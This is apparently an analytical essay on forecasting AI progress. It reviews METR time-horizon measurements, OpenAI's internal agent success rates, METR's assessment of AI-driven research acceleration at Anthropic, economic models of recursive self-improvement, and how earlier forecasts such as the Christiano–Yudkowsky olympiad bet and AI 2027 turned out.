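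Kwa and colleagues also tested models on a few real changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the staff who maintained the code. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. METR now advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. By the same ratios, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours might take someone who knows the project between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

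METR has since tried tasks that depend more on judgement. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the update. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

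This is probably because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can check code and mathematics, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. METR found that models improved at the same rate on messy and tidy tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because even METR's messiest tasks in 2025 had an automatic scorer.

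Epoch AI also tested six models on work its staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

METR has proposed another measure that has no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and a model achieve the same improvement. The model achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and most of that time went into ideas that failed. Each of six models could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and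 estimates of the expenditure horizon ran from zero to $3,300. The cost of human work is very uncertain, and this was a single contest whose entrants had already found the easy improvements. Still, unlike a task with a known solution, it tests whether a model can find something new.

### Success rates inside AI companies

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often its coding agents succeed at tasks that its researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

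The update from November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish tasks on their own. METR's curve, fitted through the middle of OpenAI's two bands of task length, turns these rates into rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
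| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI says part of the improvement may be due to researchers changing which tasks they give the agents.

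Naam compared these data with the benchmark trend at an 80% success rate. After adjusting upward for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools, Naam estimates OpenAI's internal horizon at 16 minutes. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, for a single period, when it released Gemini Argon, and Naam estimates a horizon of nine minutes from it. The benchmark estimates are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

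The 33-fold gap compares OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes with an estimated, not measured, horizon of nearly nine hours. Naam derived that estimate from ECI scores using the rule that five points double the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Some extrapolation is reasonable because OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October, but it adds uncertainty.

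Much of the gap probably comes from whose time is measured. If OpenAI's estimates describe staff who already know the code, METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long would reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Naam mentions this difference but allows only tenfold for it. Before Naam wrote, METR had also said on its results page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. That caveat answers the objection that the chart misstates what it measures, but not Naam's main criticism, which is of forecasters and investors who have read the hours literally. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart against a critic who inferred short timelines from METR's trend and others like it.

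The claim about slow growth depends on the success rate. In the table above, the 80% horizon barely rises in seven months, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, faster than METR's 2025 line. The curve is crude because it is fitted to two wide bands, and the 80% figures lie well below the shortest tasks used to fit it. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that some requests are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length. If 10% are impossible, a model must succeed at 89% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. With GPT-5's curve from earlier, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 11, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to 104. An 80% horizon in a real workplace therefore depends heavily on confusion and broken tools, so Naam had to adjust for them, and the result is fragile.

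Even a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, models would complete real tasks of a given length one and a half to three years later than the benchmark trend suggests. The delay would be longer if the gap is growing, as Naam believes, but eight months of data from one company are not enough to show that it is.

### Abilities with no trend yet

Extending METR's line means assuming that the remaining tasks are longer versions of the ones models can already do. Erdil argued in 2025 that this kind of assumption makes forecasters underestimate AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, started from estimates that language models could affect about 20% of work in the United States, measured by wages, and that automation would pay for itself in 23% of that. Productivity would therefore rise on 4.6% of tasks, by about 18%, so AI would add less than 1% to output over ten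 years. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a better version of existing chatbots, but expects AI in ten years to do many things that no current system can do.

For such tasks, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which shows that a learning algorithm small enough to fit in the genome can succeed with a lifetime's computation and data. Developers already have the computation and the data for most tasks but lack the algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding it will take between 10^30 FLOP, the most that developers may have spent already, and 10^45 FLOP, and that the search is equally likely to end in any of the 15 orders of magnitude in that range. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the 15, which gives them a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly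 higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal probability, for which there is little evidence. Erdil's prediction about the order in which abilities will arrive is more useful. Evolution had a very long time to refine sight and movement but almost none to refine scientific reasoning, so science should be easier for AI than its difficulty for people suggests.

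Erdil's criticism applies only partly to the time horizon. In 2023 the best models could do four-minute tasks and failed at almost everything that takes a day, but extending the trend in their time horizons gave a usable, if slightly late, forecast of when models would manage day-long tasks. This was possible because METR had put short and long tasks on one scale, and the long tasks needed much the same skills as the short ones. Nobody has such a scale for designing a useful evaluation or choosing a research direction. METR's staff judged every AI-designed evaluation useless, so the scores are all zero and forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

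## Whether past trends hold once AI does AI research

The ability to choose good research directions has no trend to extrapolate, yet it could affect all the other trends. An AI with this ability could help build a successor that is even better at research. The records of chess engines, human evolution and language models contain no completed example of this recursive self-improvement.

The language model trends come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, so they could steepen once AI does a large share of it. Chess engines never did research on chess engines. AlphaZero came closest, since its games trained the next version of its network, but DeepMind's researchers wrote the learning algorithm and the program could not change it. Natural selection did not become more effective as brains grew. Human culture did build on itself, as Shulman's account of primate evolution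 describes, but the brain's design still came from natural selection.

### Doublings of output per doubling of effort

Economists summarise the strength of this feedback with r, the number of times output doubles when research effort doubles. For AI software, output can mean how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computation. Easy discoveries usually come first, so each doubling of output takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. That is 1.4 times as much if r is 2, and four times as much if r is 0.5.

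While people do the research, a company has to hire more of them to keep up. Now suppose that AI does all of it, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much research effort per month, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The time needed for each doubling then changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is less than 1 whenever r is above 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

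| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 4.8 | 6.9 months | 4 months | 2.3 months |

At r = 2, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which no real process can achieve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite at a fixed date only if the time for each pass around the loop rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a few months, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

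The model also assumes that AI supplies everything research needs. But research also needs chips to run experiments, and an AI that writes better code does not produce more chips. If progress depends equally on labour and on computation for experiments, and only the labour grows, doubling it brings half as many doublings of output as doubling both would. Progress then accelerates only if r, measured with both inputs growing together, is above 2. Two METR researchers and seven economists worked through several such models in a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) says it wants to know whether to expect capabilities to grow faster than they have over the past five years.

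### What computer chips suggest about r

Chess would be convenient for measuring r, but nobody has the record of total effort that Christiano offered a prize for. In the interview with Patel, Shulman used computer chips instead. Their performance improved about a million-fold over several decades, while the labour devoted to improving them grew 18-fold.

1. A million-fold gain is log2(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 doublings of output.
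2. An 18-fold increase is log2(18) ≈ 4.2 doublings of effort.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives r ≈ 4.8.

That is far above 1, and r would still be 2.4 if labour accounted for only half the doublings. The example therefore suggests that progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Chip companies needed ever more researchers to keep up the pace, but AI systems doing the research would have more than met that need if they had improved as fast as the chips did.

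The figure may not carry over to software, though. The calculation attributes to labour whatever chipmakers achieved through their enormous spending on factories and equipment. Software has a similar problem, because AI researchers worked with rapidly growing amounts of computation. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, some apparent research gains came from bigger training runs, and extra researchers with the same chips would not reproduce them. Software might also reach efficiency limits that chips did not reach during those decades.

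A direct estimate of r for AI software is not much help yet, because published estimates of algorithmic progress put r on both sides of the threshold, even before accounting for uncertainty about how fast research effort grew. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort at AI companies had doubled every year. Patel and Han's estimate that better data and methods save 1.57-fold a year would then give an r of 0.65, since 1.57-fold is 0.65 doublings. Ho's estimate of tenfold a year would give an r of 3.3.

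### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to check whether AI research has already sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt. Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff examined data that outsiders almost never see: benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, records of efficiency gains, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

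Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before. This result depends partly on unreleased models. With only the released ones, thezvi points out, someone could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
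|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The last figure raises the most doubt about the headline. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In the first case, part of the acceleration is only a return to normal after a slow start. METR lists the unusually low growth of 2023 to 2025 as one reason its estimate might be too high. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI has sometimes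 lagged behind models' effects on real work.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the reasoning: a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it lasted. People were still in charge of the work, and staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

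Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material, but it concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

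Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports two objections from employees of rival companies, speaking in a personal capacity. They said that what METR could publish lacked rigour, and that spending on computation grew even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. METR's finding about training compute answers only part of the second objection, because AI agents run on chips too, and a company that buys more computation also gets more AI labour. Some of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI could therefore depend on spending that cannot keep growing at the same rate.

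METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, data or computation would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data came in, so its judgment is weaker support for expecting acceleration than it seems.

A doubled pace also does not show whether r is above 1. In the feedback model, a one-off fourfold rise in research effort eventually brings 2 × r extra doublings of output (one if r is 0.5), after which progress returns to its old pace. While it lasts, such a surge looks just like the start of a runaway process. The two can be told apart only by whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve.

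### From a doubled pace to a researcher's working day

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study.

1. Better methods supply only part of the growth in effective compute, and only that part has sped up, so they must have more than doubled their pace. If they used to supply half of the growth, they now have to improve three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If they used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up.
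2. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the computation for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, keeping it up takes more labour than reaching it did, so Cotra settles on roughly tenfold.

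She calls this very uncertain but notes that it is close to what Anthropic's staff report. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, says users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for an earlier model a few months before.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both numbers are rough and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites a METR study that found software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He also reports that when Anthropic's staff put the gain from Claude Mythos at fourfold, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the true gain was about 1.6-fold. Dividing 12 by the same ratio, about 2.5, gives a little under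 five, which is still within Cotra's four- to ninefold range for step 2.

The amount of code written is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa, first author on METR's 2025 paper on time horizons, notes that writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

OpenAI's data give an independent reason to doubt a tenfold gain, at least for OpenAI. To make someone ten times as fast, AI has to remove 90% of the hours their work would have taken. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of research tasks of two to eight hours on their own, and they did worst at some of the steps that the rest of the work depends on. Researchers can retry failed tasks with little effort and avoid giving agents the jobs they do badly, so the overall gain could be larger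 than these results suggest. But it seems unlikely to reach tenfold while people still do or repair so much of the work. Anthropic has not published comparable rates, and its agents may be better.

The two companies' figures also measure different things. METR's result for Anthropic is about how fast models improve, whereas OpenAI's rates are about how much of the work agents can do. OpenAI has since released data closer to METR's measure. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it published how the perplexity of its pretrained models has improved over time and proposed that other companies do the same so that everyone can monitor the pace. Perplexity is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, but it leaves out the later stages of training.

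### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

The AI Futures Project had not expected anything like METR's result. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had moved the group's forecast dates several years later, largely because it assumed that AI would help less before coding was fully automated. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November.

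Lifland and colleagues infer a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's findings. This figure follows if AI causes 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. They then use several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in labour productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
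| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising productivity gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple feedback model | sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027, because the recent pace is so much higher than the old one. The forecast therefore does not depend entirely on a runaway feedback loop. The full model adds the feedback and gives an earlier date. That date moves later again if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because AI's contribution in those runs grows less steeply than in a typical run that passes through 1.7 in November.

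No AI has yet been better than the best human researchers, so the group has no measurements at the level it is forecasting and uses differences between people instead. In the median run of the filtered model, AI's research taste matches that of a median human researcher in September 2026. The remaining question is how long AI will then take to reach the top of the human range and pass it. The group's earlier *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, likewise defined a "superhuman coder" by comparison with people, as a system that could run 30 agents for every human researcher, each completing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. None of the five simple methods uses chess ratings.

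Chess is still a useful check on forecasts of how quickly AI will go from good to best. Chess programs on home computers took nine years to climb from about international master level to above Carlsen's peak rating. In the filtered model, AI makes a loosely similar climb in research taste in five months, from September 2026 to February 2027. A much faster climb is plausible because chess engines did not help develop better engines and received a tiny fraction of the investment. But there is very little evidence on how much more an outstanding researcher adds to an AI developer's work than a median one, and the forecast date depends heavily on that difference.

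The forecast is also sensitive to METR's uncertainty. If the acceleration is 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, the share due to AI would make progress only about 1.24 times as fast. The model had given the result less than a 4% chance. That may mean the model was wrong, as Lifland and colleagues conclude, but it also makes a measurement error more likely than usual. They say their search for the model's mistake was preliminary and came to no strong conclusion. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi, who had expected fast progress before METR's study, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

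### The case that the loop is too weak

In late September 2026, six weeks before METR published, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback from AI doing AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if the AI needed no human help. He argued that returns diminish at every step: developers need exponentially more resources to keep up a steady pace, ideas get harder to find, and better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

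Naam's estimate implies a feedback loop with a gain of between 0.1 and 0.2, whereas a loop needs a gain of 1 to sustain itself. With a gain of 0.2, an improvement of 10% leads to a further 2%, which leads to a further 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. Feedback of that strength would speed up steady progress by at most 25%. This allows for the rapid progress Naam expects, but not for an explosion.

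METR's 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is well above 1.25, and it contradicts Naam's statement that there was no sign of acceleration, at least for Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks. It does not refute his estimate of the gain, because AI has only recently become useful enough to take over much of the coding, and that one-off change can push the pace above the steady rate for a while. Naam's position would be hard to defend if the pace were still 1.7 or higher after another year without a matching rise in spending.

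In November, Naam responded with OpenAI's and Google's data on real tasks, where he finds much shorter time horizons than on benchmarks. He also pointed out that Anthropic has not released data of the same quality. His complaint is fair and consistent with METR's caution about tasks that are not well specified. But a feedback loop of AI improving AI could run on well-specified tasks alone if they make up enough of AI research.

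Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that researchers can measure a model's loss on text it has not seen, how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that methods developed for narrow purposes have often turned out to be general. The Transformer, for example, began as a way to translate text. He therefore expects that AI that is good at AI research, but still worse than people at most jobs, could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a year. He expects superintelligence by 2030.

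Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel quotes, replies that choosing the measure is most of the work, because models learn to score well on a bad measure without gaining the ability it is meant to test. The AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless support Wu's point. Loss is an exception because nobody has to invent it, but a lower loss guarantees only better prediction.

A shortage of data could also slow progress. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts AI research with AlphaZero, which could play as many games as it needed and learn from each result. Developers can generate problems in mathematics and coding in much the same way, because answers there are easier to check than to find. In other fields, AI may first have to become much better at learning from few examples. Patel answers with his study with Han, which found that most gains from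 better pretraining data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do that work without expertise in the subjects the text covers, so automated researchers could do it too. This argument is persuasive for pretraining, but applies less to data for training a model to run a clinical trial or a company.

The feedback model's assumption that twice as many AI researchers supply twice as much effort is also questionable. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel and finds that adding agents helps them solve problems faster but does much less to help them solve harder ones. Sometimes the benefit stops growing. This hardly matters if research mostly needs speed, but if it needs a few ideas that no current model can have, a million copies may be little better than a hundred. Naam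 admits that the experimental data are more limited than he would like.

Erdil's later median date of 2040 for full automation reflects his doubts about how much AI will speed up AI research. His 2025 calculation suggests one reason the effect might be limited. It measures the search for a human-like learning algorithm in FLOP, and automated researchers who worked day and night would still have to wait for the computation their experiments need. They could shorten the search only by choosing better experiments, so research taste matters as much to Erdil's forecast as to the AI Futures Project's.

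Still, Erdil gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and someone who was sure that the loop was too weak would have little reason to go that high.

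## How forecasts from each source turned out

Enough older predictions about AI have reached their target dates to show how useful the different kinds of evidence were, though nobody can yet check a forecast for 2027. A correct forecast doesn't always show that the evidence behind it was a good guide, because many forecasters relied at least partly on their own judgement.

### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on that would resolve within a few years. They found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where the world's best school-age mathematicians try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave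 this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

Neither figure came from chess engines, human evolution or language model trends. Christiano said there was practically no trend to extrapolate and that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He had at first put the chance of gold at 4%, then looked through ten years of past problems and found that solving four out of six is sometimes enough for gold. Programs could already solve many geometry problems mechanically, so he thought an AI might win gold in a lucky year.

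In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, but they took two to three days, and experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages. A year later, a version of Google's general language model read the problems in ordinary English, solved five within the 4.5-hour limit and scored 35 points out of 42, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI's model also scored 35, according to Dawn (2025). Christiano confirmed that he had lost his bet.

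Christiano had agreed to give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit in that case. If two forecasters gave probabilities p and q to something that then happened, the first gains log2(p/q) bits on the second, so Yudkowsky's 16% gained log2(16/8) = 1 bit on Christiano's 8%. A reader who had trusted the two equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Had AI failed, Christiano would have gained only log2(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. He later cautioned against adjusting anyone's trust so mechanically, because neither had thought about the question for long. Both did badly in absolute terms, since a forecast of 50% would have beaten Yudkowsky's by 1.6 bits and Christiano's by 2.6.

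Christiano seems to have been right about the hardest problem. Willison, in a post about Google's result, notes that both companies' models failed the sixth problem in 2025, and the 2024 systems had run far over the time limit. The event Christiano had given a 4% chance happened in 2026, a year too late to count. In July of that year, GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reported perfect scores by models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Only seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

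Before the result, Christiano had also written down what he would conclude if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a gold medal would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on slow, smooth scaling. He would not conclude much about trend extrapolation, or about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. That was a sensible reading, since the bet tested how soon AI would be good at mathematics, and both forecasters expected that to take longer than it did.

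A smaller test in the same month favored Christiano. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), a transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky suggested that a new program called EfficientZero might falsify Christiano's view. The program learned Atari games from about two hours of play, and Yudkowsky at first thought this was a ten- to hundredfold gain in efficiency. A better estimate was about fourfold, and Christiano guessed that efficiency had grown fourfold and twofold in the two previous years. DeepMind also published similar results almost immediately, so no outsider had moved far ahead of it. Yudkowsky conceded the point.

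### From simple sums to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2021, a user who put in a lot of effort could get a language model to add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The next five years went as follows. Most of the 2026 results come from Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

| Date | Result |
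|---|---|
| Early 2022 | An OpenAI theorem prover solves many American school-contest problems and two from the IMO |
| July 2024 | Silver-medal score at the IMO |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal scores |
| About the end of 2025 | GPT-5 solves an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model settles the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem |
| July 2026 | Perfect scores at the IMO |
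| September 2026 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases 706 significant results at once |
| November 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis |

The entry for GPT-5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, which credits the mathematician Johannes Schmitt.

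Forecasters kept underestimating this progress even after it was well under way. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had not expected even the weaker "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis to be proved in his lifetime. OpenAI's model proved it on 6 October, six weeks before the full result.

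Chess programs took 49 years to get from a beginner's level to above the best human. Language models got from unreliable arithmetic to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about five. This comparison somewhat overstates how quickly AI improved at mathematics, because it depends on the starting date chosen. Programs that prove theorems in logic date from the 1950s, and counting from then, the progress took about seventy years, most of them spent far below human level. The endpoint is unclear too, because Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof, and another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been circulating a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which experts are still checking. The hundreds of other open problems that AI has helped solve since September are better evidence than any single theorem, since no mathematician has ever worked on that scale.

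Even allowing generously for these doubts, anyone who expected AI to need decades for mathematics because it had needed decades for chess would have been wrong. Computers can check results in both fields, but language models had centuries of written mathematics to learn from and far more funding than chess engines. Grace expected different skills to cross the human range at different times, and this has held up better, because METR's staff still found AI-designed evaluations useless in the month of the Riemann proof.

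Reasoning from evolution deserves some credit. Erdil used it in 2025 to argue that science should be easier for AI than people expect. Models were already doing well at olympiad problems by then, so his argument partly explained known facts, but it was right about the direction, unlike the forecasts from Tao and the superforecasters.

### Kokotajlo's five-year forecast

Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 Looks Like" is a fairer test of forecasting from the trend in language models. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and described year by year what would happen if companies kept scaling up the models of the time. According to Astral Codex Ten, a reader who didn't know the date could take it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Astral Codex Ten lists three errors. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in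 mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which never came.

In the first two cases, events moved faster than the essay predicted. The third forecast depended on how people would choose to use the technology, which Kokotajlo could not have predicted from any trend in model ability. The blogger who graded the essay had joined Kokotajlo's team by then, so the grade may be generous. Readers also remember this essay, out of many written in 2021, because it did well. Still, the forecast was unusually detailed, and its success came mostly from the trend and Kokotajlo's willingness to take it seriously.

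His forecasts show how much that willingness mattered. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), in early 2020 his median for human-level AI was about 2050. By November, after GPT-3, he gave even odds that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. In 2021 Eli Lifland, later his co-author, still forecast 2060. Lifland distrusted early dates because people who already expect AI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. In July 2022 he admitted he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, one in mathematics, and moved his forecast to 2050. Discounting forecasts for bias was reasonable, but it did worse than following the models' results.

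### AI 2027 after a year and a half

Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published the promised sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In its scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research. Superintelligence follows by about the start of 2028. Two models supported the dates. One extended METR's time horizons, and the other started from benchmark scores and added time for the gaps between benchmarks and real work.

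The title "AI 2027" misled many readers. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The most likely year is earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of later years. If someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other 50% over the following decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029.

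AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but the company reached the predicted $500 billion valuation four months late. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as the group's model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on its published chart, which contained an error.

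The overall 65% depends on how the group weighted these results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so weighting all predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. In November they estimated that the amount by which AI was speeding up AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

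Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved later and then earlier again:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

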